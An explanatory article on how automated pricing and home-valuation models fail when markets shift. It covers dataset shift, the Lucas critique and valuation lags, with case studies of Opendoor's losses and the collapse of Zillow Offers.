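# When markets change under automated pricing models: failures, detection, adaptation and safeguards

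## What happens to a pricing model when its market changes?

Automated pricing models are programs that use past transactions to set or recommend prices. Airlines use them for seats, lenders for interest rates, and property companies and tax offices for homes. Most work in two steps. An analyst first fits a statistical model to historical data to estimate something the firm cannot observe directly, such as how many customers will buy at each price, what a house would sell for, or how likely a borrower is to default. The program then uses the estimate to choose a price. A shop charges the price with the highest expected profit, a lender adds a margin for expected losses, and a house buyer bids somewhat below the predicted resale price.

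Besbes, Phillips and Zeevi (2010), in *Testing the Validity of a Demand Model*, describe the standard pricing problem for a shop. A share λ(x) of customers will buy at price x, and each unit costs the seller x₀, so the expected profit per customer is (x − x₀)λ(x). The seller does not know λ, so it estimates λ from past sales and chooses the x that maximizes profit. They also assume, in passing, that λ stays the same while the seller uses that price.

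That last assumption is a form of stationarity, which means that the process generating the data keeps the same statistical behaviour over time. An ice-cream seller's takings may swing wildly with the weather, but demand is still stationary if a hot Saturday brings the same crowd, on average, this year as last. *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (Jiang and Zhao, 2026) explains that in pricing research, the term means that consumers keep reacting to prices and product features in the same way. It adds that most studies of pricing with unknown demand assume stationarity, which can be reasonable over a short horizon.

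### Kinds of shift

Covariate shift is the statistical term for a change in a model's inputs while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. The same problem can affect a used-car dealer whose pricing program is based on ten years of sales, nearly all of them small petrol cars, with a few diesel vans. If a nearby building firm closes and dozens of vans come in, the mix of vehicles changes, but vans sell for the same prices as before. The shift can still cost the dealer money, because the program's estimate for vans is based on very few sales.

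If the price of diesel doubles, a diesel van of the same age and mileage sells for much less. This is concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same inputs now imply a different price or risk. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example in credit scoring. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any model that learns from examples, since no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation. The model can only be corrected with new examples whose outcomes are known. A van dealer gets those within weeks, but a mortgage lender may wait years to find out which borrowers default.

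The first electric car poses a different problem. The program will price it by extending the pattern for petrol cars, and the price may be right, but the dealer can't confirm it from ten years of sales that include no electric cars. Technically this is an extreme covariate shift, but the dealer can't fix it by reweighting old sales, as with the vans, because there are no electric car sales to give more weight.

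Finally, the pricing rule itself can cause the shift. People learn that the dealer's online quotes don't account for rust, and they bring in rusty cars from all over the county.

### The Lucas critique

The classic argument about such responses comes from the economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Lucas criticised the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. In those models, a fixed function with parameters θ links next year's economy to this year's economy, policy and random shocks. Economists estimated θ from history, then simulated other policies with θ held constant. Lucas objected that θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, who do what is best for them given what they expect. A new policy changes what they expect and therefore changes θ.

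Lucas's most concrete case is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Existing estimates treated the credit as permanent, but firms that expect it to lapse hurry to buy while it lasts. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, he calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the capital stock firms want by about seven times as much as the standard method implied. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, it was about 4.5 times as much. Both figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected more realistic delays to shrink them. The response depended on what firms expected of the credit, which the standard method left out.

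A shop that holds an occasional 20% sale will record a large jump in purchases, partly because customers stock up before the price goes back up. If the shop makes the discount permanent because of those records, it will not get the same jump every week.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well. Forecasters of the time refitted their equations often, made little use of data from before 1947, and shifted their estimates to offset recent errors, all of which kept short-term forecasts accurate while the models' parameters, θ, drifted. But he argued that this accuracy is no evidence about the effects of a new policy. An automated pricing system both forecasts demand under the present prices, where frequent refitting helps, and chooses new prices, where refitting may not help. Lucas added that if a policy follows a stable rule that people understand, their responses become predictable too,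 and economists can try to estimate how θ changes with the rule.

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after a firm deploys a model with parameters θ. Retraining on those data changes θ, which changes D(θ) again, so the firm may keep retraining and always have a slightly wrong model. This can happen even if nobody anticipates anything. In an example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a lender charges more interest to people with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher payments make default more likely. The lender's records then seem to confirm the prediction. Lenders can also change their own conduct once they rely on a model, and economists have examined this possibility in the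 pre-2007 American mortgage market.

### Lasting, gradual and temporary changes

A regime shift is a lasting change in how a market behaves, for example in the level or volatility of demand or in how buyers respond to price. If it happens at one date, statisticians call that date a structural break. Jiang and Zhao cite the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as causes of abrupt changes in demand. Slower changes include those in price sensitivity over a product's life and the effect of persistent inflation on what people are willing to pay.

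*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes two forms of slow change. The parameters of the market may shift a little at each step, or an old and a new pattern may coexist until the new one takes over, as when customers move one by one from a shop to its app. Old patterns can also return, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) classifies as a separate type called recurrent drift. How fast a change arrives does not determine how long it lasts. A new sales tax and a snowstorm both cut sales overnight, but only the snowstorm's effect is gone within days.

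The right response depends mostly on how long the change lasts, which nobody knows at the time. After a lasting change, the old data are misleading and the firm should drop them or give them less weight, but after a temporary change, the new data are misleading.

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) documents a case where the same algorithm erred in opposite directions, depending on what the market did after homes were valued. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, values homes for property tax and revalues a third of its territory each year. Between 2017 and 2022, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods in the southern suburbs nearly doubled, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. The county's machine-learning system, first used in those suburbs in 2023, valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached. That same year, growth stalled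 in the neighbourhoods that had been rising fastest, so their new values were too high. In Chicago, where the county had introduced the system in 2021, prices in the fast-rising neighbourhoods kept rising, so their values ended up too low.

### What a wrong price costs

Suppose a shop with no costs sells 100 − p units a day at price p. Its daily revenue is p(100 − p), which is highest at a price of 50, where it sells 50 units and earns 2,500 a day. Now demand changes, but the price stays at 50.

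| Demand | Best price | Revenue at best price | Revenue at 50 | Loss from the old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − p | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 60 − p | 30 | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| 140 − p | 70 | 4,900 | 4,500 | 400 |

When demand falls, the shop's revenue drops by 2,000. Perfect and instant adaptation would recover only 400 of that, because no price could have saved the other 1,600. When demand rises, revenue at the old price goes up by 2,000, so the owner has little reason to suspect that a better price would earn another 400. Keeping the old price loses 400 in both cases, which is 44% of the available revenue in the weak market and 8% in the strong one.

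The two losses match because, for demand of a − p, revenue equals a²/4 − (p − a/2)². The best price is a/2, and the loss is the square of the distance from it, here 20². Small errors therefore lose little revenue, with a price 10% away from the best one losing 1%.

The same holds near the top of any smooth revenue curve. Javanmard and Nazerzadeh (2016), in *Dynamic Pricing in High-dimensions*, derive it with a Taylor expansion. Write r(p) for expected revenue and p* for the best price. The slope of r at p* is zero, so the first term that matters is the squared one:

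r(p) = r(p*) + ½ r″(p̃)(p − p*)², for some p̃ between p and p*.

If the curvature r″ never exceeds C in absolute value, the loss is at most C/2 times the squared price error. Theoretical bounds on regret, the revenue lost compared with a seller who always knew the true demand, often start from this fact. But it guarantees a small loss only when the price error is modest. If demand in the example falls to 45 − p, a price of 50 sells nothing, and the shop loses the roughly 506 it could have earned.

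The shop loses only a quarter of 1% of its revenue when its price is 5% off, but a firm that buys assets can lose its whole profit when its forecast is 5% too high. Suppose it pays $300,000 for a house that it expects to resell for $315,000. If that forecast is 5% too high, the house sells for $300,000 and the firm makes no profit. If it is 10% too high, the firm loses about $14,000, before any costs. Every dollar of overestimate takes a dollar off the result, so a model can easily be accurate enough to set prices but far too inaccurate to guide purchases. The firm also repeats the loss with each house it buys before it notices the error, which is why Zillow, an American property company that bought homes on algorithmic forecasts, comes up so often in this subject.

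A small change in the market can cause a disproportionately large loss. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (Feng and Rezaeimoghadam, 2026) studies a seller who meets one buyer at a time, each with a maximum price they will pay. If that maximum is $80, charging $79 loses $1 of possible revenue, while charging $81 loses all $80. A tiny fall in the maximum can therefore lead a buyer to refuse a price that sold yesterday. Across many buyers with different maximums, these sudden losses average out, and demand falls smoothly as the price p rises, as in 100 − p. They do not average out when one customer makes up the whole sale, or when every buyer can get the same thing elsewhere at the same price.

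The seller also observes only whether the buyer bought. A refusal is an obvious warning, but an acceptance doesn't show how much more the buyer would have paid, so a price that has become too low can stay that way for a long time.

### Why accuracy on past data is weak evidence

Modellers normally test a model on records they held back when fitting it. If they choose those records at random, the test data come from the same months as the training data, so relying on the result means assuming stationarity. An out-of-time test uses data from a later period.

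A model can perform much worse on later data than on data from the period it was trained on. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, collected 802,863 contracts from Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of real events, and predicted from each contract's terms whether its trading volume would reach $1,000. They scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random contract that reached $1,000 above a random one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.940 when trained and tested on contracts from the same period, but 0.577 when trained on contracts up to a cutoff in late 2025 and tested on later ones.

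About 77% of the later contracts used a form of question that was absent from the training data. The score was 0.575 on those contracts and 0.778 on contracts with familiar forms, so inputs outside the old range were a large part of the problem. Mahrous and Di Pietro also updated the model one part at a time. Updating how text is turned into features raised the share of variation in trading volume that the model explained from 1% to 25%. Re-estimating how features relate to volume raised it to 77%. This points to a change in that relation, known as concept shift, but re-estimating it on recent data also gives the model its first examples of the new question forms, so the two explanations overlap.

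Collapses this large are not typical. In a comparison of models that predict clicks on advertisements, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found that using random test data raised AUC by about 0.014 from one starting date and made almost no difference from another. The choice of test can still affect which model a firm picks. In *TabReD* (2024), a set of industrial datasets that includes Russian housing data, the lead of XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, shrank when the test data came from a later period.

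Out-of-time tests are better, but they cover only changes that have already happened. When Mahrous and Di Pietro moved their cutoff to early 2026, the training data included the new kinds of contract and the score was back at 0.906, so an analyst who ran only that test would have approved the method.

Even in a market that never changes, a model can predict demand poorly and still set good prices. Besbes, Phillips and Zeevi draw two clearly different demand curves, with best prices of $5 and $6, and point out that a seller using the wrong curve may lose very little. In data from a car-loan company, they found cases where standard tests of fit rejected a simple model even though the profit from its prices was statistically indistinguishable from the best achievable.

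More worryingly, a pricing model can match the sales records perfectly and still recommend the wrong price. Bertsimas and Kallus (2016), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, imagine a university shop that buys hoodies for $19 and has sold them at $20 on some days and $28 on others. Two analysts build demand models that both match the records perfectly. One implies that $20 is the better price, with an expected profit of $1.11 a day against $1.00 at $28. The other implies that $28 is better, with $1.36 a day against $1.07 at $20. The models differ on what customers on the $20 days would have done at $28, which the records cannot show. In the second model, those customers were more willing to buy than the ones who came on the $28 days. Collecting more records of the same kind would not settle which model is right. The shop would have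 to set its price at random for a while and see who buys.

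## Why do automated home valuations lag when the housing market turns?

An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a property's value from sales records and property features. Lenders use AVMs to check that a house is worth more than the loan against it. iBuyers, companies that make fast algorithmic offers for homes and then resell the homes, use AVMs to decide what to bid. A good AVM can distinguish a $300,000 house from a $350,000 one and still overvalue both by 3% a few months after prices start to fall.

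### How the models work

Hedonic regression treats a house as a bundle of features and estimates a price for each one. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, use a version that amounts to

log(price) = H·B + μ + ε

H lists the features of the house, such as floor area, age and type of garage, and B gives the value of each. μ is the general level of prices in one zip code in one quarter. ε is everything else that affects the price, such as the view or a neglected house next door. An analyst estimates B and μ from past sales, then uses them to estimate the price of an unsold house from its features.

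Another method imitates human appraisers by finding recent sales nearby and adjusting their prices for differences between the homes. If a similar house with one bathroom fewer sold for $290,000 in March, and a bathroom adds $12,000, the estimate starts at $302,000. The program must then adjust for market price changes since March, which requires a price index. A repeat-sales index, such as the Case-Shiller index for the United States, uses homes that have sold at least twice. If a house sold for $200,000 in 2018 and $260,000 in 2021, that is evidence that prices rose 30% between those dates, whatever the house's features. A regression on many such pairs of sales gives a price level for each month.

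Newer AVMs use neural networks, which can analyze photographs and can learn that a pool adds more value in Phoenix than in Seattle without an analyst specifying it. But they still learn mainly from completed sales.

Whatever the valuation method, the value of an extra bathroom changes slowly, while the general price level μ can move by a percent or two in a month. A change in μ is a concept shift, because the same house now has a different price. The model can correct for this change only as fast as houses sell.

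### Where the lag comes from

A sale price is already old when it enters the records. Opendoor's *Form 10-K* for 2023, the annual report of the largest iBuyer, estimates that an ordinary sale takes over 40 days on average to get from contract to closing. A sale that closes in mid-September therefore shows a price agreed in early August. American home values stopped falling for a month in September 2022, and Zillow's *Home Price Declines Moderated in September, Thanks To Temporary Mortgage Rate Relief* (2022) suggests that the cause was a dip in mortgage rates in August.

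Indices add to the delay by averaging. The housing blog Calculated Risk (2022), in *CoreLogic*, notes that the property-data company CoreLogic's index is a weighted average over three months. An equally weighted average of August, September and October would be centred on September. Publication adds several weeks. On 6 December 2022, CoreLogic's newest figure was for October and Case-Shiller's was for September. CoreLogic's headline figure that day was annual growth of 10.1%, although prices had fallen slightly during October. Annual growth can stay high for months after a peak because it compares prices with those of a year earlier.

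Sellers also withdraw homes instead of cutting prices. By October 2022, the monthly mortgage payment on a typical American home had risen 77% in a year. Yet Zillow's *Home prices plateau as high mortgage rates chill market* (2022) reported that values had risen 0.1% since September, while sales and new listings were both 24% lower than a year before. Owners with low-rate mortgages had good reason not to move. The shock mostly reduced the number of sales, and an AVM that learns only from prices has no record of the deals that fell through.

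Suppose prices are falling by 1.5% a month and the evidence is two months old. A house that was worth $300,000 two months ago is now worth about $291,000. The AVM's estimate is still $300,000, which is 3% too high before any modelling error. Each further month of averaging or delay adds about 1.5% more.

A model can correct for the lag by carrying the recent trend forward, which works well until the trend changes. If prices rose by 1.5% a month up to a peak two months ago and have fallen by 1.5% a month since, the newest evidence is the peak price of $300,000. The trend adjustment raises this to $309,000, but the true value is $291,000, so the adjustment doubles the error from $9,000 to $18,000.

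Asking prices, price cuts and time on the market respond sooner than completed sales, but they give false alarms. Zillow's *Shift Toward Seasonal Norms Could Benefit Buyers, Renters* (2021) reported that monthly price growth had slowed from 2% in July 2021 to 1.3% in October. The share of listings with a price cut had nearly doubled since April, and homes were taking ten days to find a buyer instead of seven. These changes could have been the start of a downturn, but Zillow's economists correctly attributed them to the normal autumn slowdown. Prices rose another 10.7% in the first half of 2022, according to the *Fourth Quarter Full Year 2022 Financial Results Media Call* from Fannie Mae, a large government-backed buyer of mortgages. An iBuyer that had cut its bids in October would have lost purchases just before a very profitable spring.

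### From today's value to the resale price

A lender mostly needs to know what a house is worth now, while an iBuyer needs to know what it will sell for after repairs, listing and closing. In the example, if prices keep falling at the same rate and the resale takes three months, the house sells for about $278,000, over 7% below the AVM's estimate. The lag in the evidence accounts for 3 percentage points of that gap. The rest is a forecasting error, which would remain even if the AVM had valued the house correctly on the day of purchase.

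Buchak and colleagues measured how much room iBuyers have for such errors. They used property records from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County near Atlanta, including more than 6,000 iBuyer purchases and sales. iBuyers resold about half their homes within three months and three-quarters within six. On average, they sold a house for about 5% more than they had paid. They paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for comparable homes and sold for 1.6% more than other sellers did. With the same discount and premium, the iBuyer in the example would pay about $289,200 and resell for $282,600. It would have to cover the $6,600 loss, as well as repairs, interest and selling costs, from the fee it charges the seller.

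The study also found that house features and the price level for each zip code and quarter explained over 80% of the variation in iBuyers' prices, compared with 68% for everyone else's. Buchak and colleagues take this as evidence that iBuyers price by algorithm and make little use of information that isn't in a database. Part of the gap may reflect iBuyers' preference for standard houses, which are easier for any buyer to price.

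This good fit does not show that an AVM can keep up with the market. The regression estimates each quarter's price level from all the sales in that quarter, while an iBuyer bidding in the second week of the quarter has to guess that level. Without the local price levels, features explained only about half the variation in iBuyers' prices, though much of that drop in fit comes from leaving out location rather than timing.

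iBuyers limited their errors by being choosy. Buchak and colleagues fitted a hedonic model to sales from 2006 to 2012, worked out which kinds of house it priced badly, and then checked what iBuyers bought later. iBuyers bought nothing in the hardest-to-price quarter of houses, and nothing with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. Sticking to standard houses helps against mistakes about single homes, which partly cancel out over thousands of purchases, and against owners who know about a leak that the algorithm doesn't. It helps much less when the whole market falls, because then all the errors have the same sign. The data end in 2018, before iBuyers had been through a national downturn, so the 5% spread is a fair-weather figure.

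An iBuyer also can't wait for better evidence. When Buchak and colleagues simulated a dealer that had perfect information but bought slowly, its market share fell almost to zero, because sellers were paying for speed.

### Zillow's forecasts of autumn 2021

Housing forecasts have a poor record at turning points. In spring 2020, CoreLogic predicted that prices would fall 1.3% over the following year, and Zillow predicted a fall of 2% to 3% (Lambert, 2021, *Where Zillow says home prices are headed in 2022*). Prices instead rose in one of the strongest booms on record.

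By autumn 2021, Zillow was among the most optimistic forecasters. Its *October 2021-October 2022 Home Value & Sale Forecast* (2021) predicted that home values would grow 13.6% over those twelve months. The table compares the rival forecasts that Lambert (2021) collected in *Zillow changes its 2022 real estate outlook* with the outcomes that Zillow, CoreLogic and Fannie Mae later reported.

| Forecaster | Period | Forecast | Outcome |
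|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | To end of 2022 | +16% | About +9% in 2022 (Fannie Mae index) |
| Zillow | October 2021 to October 2022 | +13.6% | +11.9% (Zillow index) |
| Fannie Mae | 2022 | +7.9% | About +9% (Fannie Mae index) |
| CoreLogic | 12 months from autumn 2021 | +1.9% | +10.1% in the year to October 2022 (CoreLogic index) |
| Mortgage Bankers Association | To end of 2022 | −2.5% | About +9% in 2022 (Fannie Mae index) |

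Zillow's forecast was quite good, and far better than the cautious ones, but it would have been little help to a company buying houses in May 2022, because a single twelve-month figure doesn't show when in the year prices will rise. Nearly all the growth came before the summer. Zillow's index peaked in June, fell 0.4% over two months and then stayed flat. A house bought in October 2021 and resold in April gained from the boom, while one bought in May and resold in October did not.

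Fannie Mae came close on prices even though it had expected the 30-year mortgage rate to reach 3.4% by the end of 2022, and the rate ended the year at 6.42%. The national figure also averaged over large differences between cities. In the year to October 2022, home values rose 23.3% in Miami and 6.4% in Phoenix, but only 2.3% in Austin, where they had risen 44.3% the year before.

### Opendoor in 2022

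The rise in mortgage rates hit Opendoor much harder than Zillow, because Zillow had announced in November 2021 that it would stop buying homes. iBuyers kept buying in late 2021, even as the Federal Reserve chair hinted at higher rates (Fortune, 2023). In March 2022, the Case-Shiller index was still up 20.8% from a year earlier.

In August, an estimated 42% of the homes Opendoor sold, and 76% of those in Phoenix, went for less than the company had paid, according to figures from the research firm YipitData quoted by Calculated Risk (2022) in *Bloomberg*. For the third quarter, Opendoor (2022) reported a net loss of $928 million, including a $573 million write-down on homes it had not yet sold. The write-down was about 10% of those homes' book value, according to Real Estate News (2022). Opendoor had expected a slowdown, but it told shareholders that prices had dropped "much faster and sharper"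 than it had forecast (The Real Deal, *Opendoor posts $1B loss as market slowed faster than expected*, 2022).

For 2022, Opendoor (2023) reported write-downs of $737 million, up from $56 million in 2021, and a net loss of $1.35 billion. The market's turn can't explain all of that loss, since the company also lost $662 million in 2021, when home prices rose by almost 19%. The increase in write-downs is a better measure of the turn's cost than the net loss.

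Opendoor's 10% write-down was much larger than the fall in Fannie Mae's national index, which dropped only 1.4% in the second half of 2022. Part of the gap comes from where Opendoor owned homes, since prices fell faster in several western cities. Part comes from accounting, because a write-down allows for selling costs, and Opendoor also assumed that prices would keep falling. Ordinary owners could also wait for a better offer, while Opendoor paid $355 million in interest that year and had thousands of empty houses to sell. Index prices come partly from sellers who were free to refuse low offers, so they may have been too optimistic a guide to what Opendoor could get.

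Opendoor responded by buying 64% fewer homes in the fourth quarter than a year earlier, but it still held 12,788 at the end of December. On the homes it sold that quarter, it lost about 7 cents per dollar of revenue after repair, holding and selling costs. Quick repricing was not enough because, according to the annual report for 2023, the models' daily recalibration protects new offers but not homes that Opendoor already owns or has agreed to buy.

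### How Opendoor prices now

Opendoor's algorithms produce a valuation and a measure of confidence in it, and staff review each final offer. In addition to charging a 5% service fee, the company bids below the valuation by a discount it calls the spread. It widens the spread when prices are hard to predict, which leaves more room for error but puts off sellers. In the third quarter of 2025, the company bought 1,169 homes, a third as many as a year earlier, according to Inman's *New Opendoor CEO's plan* (2025).

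Kaz Nejatian, who became chief executive that September, rejected the cautious approach, calling it "a bad strategy" to slow purchases for the sake of a large spread, according to RISMedia. He planned to buy many homes and resell them quickly. Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026) reports that purchases rose 46% from the previous quarter and that the company cut the time it held homes by 23%. Its *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026, purchases were up 149% from a year earlier and the margin after direct costs had risen by 1.4 percentage points.

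Faster resale reduces the risk because the company doesn't have to forecast as far ahead. If a company cuts its holding time from 100 days to 77 while prices fall by 1.5% a month, it saves about 1.1% of the price of each house. If it also narrows its spread by 2 points to attract sellers, it is less protected than before. The higher margin in 2026 suggests that the plan suits the present market, but it is weak evidence of how the plan would perform in a repeat of 2022.

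### What the American rule requires

Six American agencies issued a quality-control rule for AVMs in 2024, and it took effect on 1 October 2025, according to FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). The rule covers mortgage lenders and firms that package mortgages into securities when they use an AVM to value a borrower's main home. It does not cover an iBuyer that bids with its own money.

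CFPB's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Help Ensure Credibility and Integrity* describes a rule requiring these institutions to have policies and controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination law. The rule sets no maximum error or maximum age for the sales data, and it has no special provision for a turning market. A lender could use out-of-time tests to meet the confidence standard, but the rule lets it choose the method.

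Random testing can easily miss the lag. Suppose a lender compares its AVM's estimates with the prices of homes that close on the same day. If prices are falling by 1.5% a month and buyers agreed those prices 40 days earlier, the sale prices are about 2% above current values. An AVM that is 3% too high would appear only about 1% too high.

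## Did a changed market sink Zillow's house-buying business?

Zillow opened its house-buying business, Zillow Offers, in April 2018 and announced its closure in November 2021. In the last quarter before the announcement, the business lost $422 million before tax, even though American house prices were still rising. Zillow's managers blamed unpredictable prices. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had overridden the pricing model and paid too much. The two sides agreed to settle in October 2026, and no trial has decided which account is right.

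### From launch to closure

Zillow's 2026 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in the shareholders' lawsuit describes a plan to make a small profit on each of a very large number of homes, because bigger margins would have driven sellers elsewhere.

On its earnings call of 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) said the plan had required it to forecast house prices three to six months ahead. The company had also publicly committed to keeping its average result within 200 basis points (2%) of breakeven, or $7,000 either way on a $350,000 house. Forecasts that were 3% too high on average would miss that target. Staff had tested the plan on historical data and in simulations.

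The pandemic briefly froze the housing market in 2020, and then a boom began. Zillow kept losing houses to rivals with better offers, according to the *Brief in Opposition* that the shareholders' law firm, Hagens Berman, wrote in reply to Zillow's petition. In May 2021, Zillow publicly acknowledged that it needed a more accurate algorithm to grow. On 5 August, it told investors that it had doubled its purchases in a single quarter and credited better pricing models. One was a neural-network version of the Zestimate, the home value that Zillow publishes on its website.

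On 18 October, Zillow confirmed that it had stopped making new purchases for the rest of the year, and gave a backlog of renovations as the reason. Two weeks later, analysts at KeyBanc reported that Zillow had priced 66% of the homes it had on sale below what it had paid for them. Reports followed that the company hoped to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, partly to institutional investors, according to Inman (2021).

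Zillow (2021) announced the closure on 2 November, with a $304 million write-down for the third quarter and a plan to cut a quarter of its staff. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own.

At the end of September, Zillow owned 9,790 homes. Zillow's *Exhibit 99.2* (2021), part of its filing with the securities regulator, lists the inventory at $3.76 billion, nearly eight times its value at the start of the year. The write-down was about $31,000 a home, or 7.5% of their cost.

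Zillow also tracked its unit economics, the average return on a home after the costs of buying, repairing, holding and selling it. In the second quarter of 2021, the average return was a profit of 576 basis points. For the fourth quarter, Zillow forecast a loss of 500 to 700 basis points before interest, a swing of about 1,200. On a $350,000 house, that would turn a profit of about $20,000 into a loss of about $21,000.

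### The two explanations

Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors that prices had moved more than Zillow had modelled as possible, and that its forecasts had missed in both directions. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," he said. Allen Parker, the finance chief, said that Zillow decided to buy faster after a good first quarter, but its forecasts were not keeping up with the rise in prices. In the second half of the year, price growth slowed sharply, though Parker stressed that prices were still rising, and Zillow found that it had paid more for homes than it now expected to get back.

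The shareholders' account starts in March 2021 with Project Ketchup, an internal programme they say Zillow set up to catch up with its rivals. *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises their complaint, which draws partly on information from former employees. Zillow had previously combined an algorithm's estimate with pricing analysts' judgement. Under Project Ketchup, purchasing managers allegedly added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's price across the whole system. The shareholders also allege that under the programme Zillow did less repair work and paid lower rates for it, that many contractors then turned Zillow down, and that unsold houses piled up as a result.

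Zillow concedes part of this in its petition. It describes adjustments it made during the boom to avoid offering sellers too little, and acknowledges that they began to overshoot when price growth slowed in the summer of 2021. Both sides therefore accept that Zillow adjusted its offers upward, but they disagree about why it did so and whether investors should have known. The programme's name, its starting date and the 7% figure all come from the shareholders.

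In their pure forms, the two explanations predict different things.

| Evidence | If the market outran the model | If managers overbid |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors | Too low while growth speeds up, too high once it slows | Offers too high from spring 2021 |
| Purchases | Few while the model is too low, more once growth slows | A jump soon after March 2021 |
| Start of losses | After growth slows | When Zillow resells the first homes bought with overlays |
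| Rivals | Similar losses at the same time | Much smaller losses |

### When the errors appeared

The second-quarter profit supports management's account. The return of 576 basis points was nearly four percentage points above the top of the target range, so Zillow had badly underestimated resale prices. Zillow held homes for three to six months, so it would have bought most of the homes it sold that quarter before April, too early for the alleged overlays to have had much effect.

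A model that lags in a rising market needs an upward correction, so some kind of overlay was reasonable in spring 2021, whatever the motive.

The purchases are harder to explain by the market alone. If Zillow's forecasts were still too low that spring, as Parker said, its offers should have kept losing to those of its rivals. Instead, its purchases doubled between the first quarter and the second, while prices were still rising fast, so something must have made its offers more attractive. In August, Zillow credited its new models and strong demand from sellers, while the shareholders credit the overlays. A real improvement in the model could have caused the jump in purchases, but so could paying too much for homes. Stock analysts took the jump as a sign that the improvements were working.

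The losses came later than they would have if the overlays were the only cause. Zillow attributed the write-down to homes it bought in the third quarter. If managers had been adding too much to offers since March, the homes from the second quarter should have lost money too. Rapid price growth may have hidden the problem, because a house that Zillow overpaid for by 5% in April would have been worth the price by July if values rose 2% a month.

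Fortune (2021) used figures from Bank of America to argue that Zillow had bought heavily just as the market peaked. The number of homes sold for between $250,000 and $500,000 was 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but by autumn the year-over-year increase was only about 3%. The slowdown was less dramatic than it looks, because the pandemic was holding sales down in May 2020 and even an ordinary month would have been well above that level. The figures also measure the number of sales, not prices, which kept rising.

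### How large the errors were

Suppose Zillow's sales records were two months old and it expected to resell a house in four months, so it had to project prices over six months. At July's growth rate of 2% a month, prices would rise 12.6%. At October's rate of 1.3%, they would rise 8.1%, so a forecast based on July's rate would be about 4% too high. Growth slowed gradually, so the actual error from the slowdown was probably smaller.

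Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on the homes it sold in the fourth quarter. The national slowdown could therefore explain much of the loss, but probably not all of it, unless prices slowed much more in the cities where Zillow was buying.

Zillow's own economists were forecasting 13.6% growth, which adds to the doubt. If Zillow had paid the current market value for its houses, it would have had little reason, on that forecast, to write them down by 7.5%. The allowance for selling costs explains some of the gap. Zillow's wish to sell thousands of homes quickly may explain some more, since bulk investors usually want a discount. But Zillow had very likely paid well over the market value for many of the homes, or had bid on the assumption of even faster growth.

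Hagens Berman argues more precisely that Zillow's error rate, which it puts at up to 7% in some instances, was about the same size as the alleged overlays. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because 7% is the most that managers allegedly added to an offer, so the average was presumably lower. The error rate also appears to be the bottom of Zillow's range for fourth-quarter returns, which are calculated after repair and selling costs and don't measure forecasting error. A 3% overlay combined with a 4% forecasting error would produce the same loss.

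### How rivals did

Opendoor faced the same national slowdown but wrote down only $56 million in all of 2021, less than a fifth of what Zillow wrote down in one quarter. When Zillow stopped buying in October, its competitors announced that they were still buying homes. If the market had changed too much for any model to follow, Opendoor should have had similar trouble. This comparison is the strongest evidence that Zillow's problem was largely its own.

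The comparison with Opendoor is not conclusive, because Opendoor meant to stay in business and could wait for better prices. Opendoor may also have overpaid in the summer of 2021 and avoided losses because the market boomed in early 2022.

Opendoor took a large write-down in the downturn of 2022. *One Year Later* (2022) finds that it was nearly identical to Zillow's per home in inventory. A big enough change in the market can evidently cost an iBuyer this much without anyone overriding a model, so the size of Zillow's loss does not prove that its managers overbid. But Zillow, unlike Opendoor, lost that much while prices were rising.

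The evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations, close to the one in Zillow's petition. The model's estimates were too low during the boom, people raised the offers to compensate, and the offers stayed too high as growth slowed. The change in the market was fairly mild, but the higher offers had left Zillow with little protection against it. The public figures are not detailed enough to divide the loss between the two causes.

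Zillow's pricing error caused such large losses because the company had bought homes so quickly. A 7.5% write-down on the $491 million of homes it held at the end of 2020 would have cost it only about $37 million.

### The renovation backlog

Zillow sold 3,032 homes in the third quarter. At that rate, it would have needed nearly ten months to sell the 9,790 it still owned, but its business depended on forecasts three to six months ahead. Parker blamed an industry-wide shortage of renovation workers, but he also admitted that Zillow had overestimated how quickly it could expand its operations. That admission is consistent with the shareholders' claim about contractors but doesn't confirm it.

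The backlog cannot explain much of the $304 million write-down, because houses were gaining value in late 2021 while they awaited renovation. The delay did add interest, taxes and upkeep, but interest for the house-buying business was only about $16 million that quarter. More seriously, the backlog made Zillow depend on prices much further ahead, just after it had learned how poor its forecasts were.

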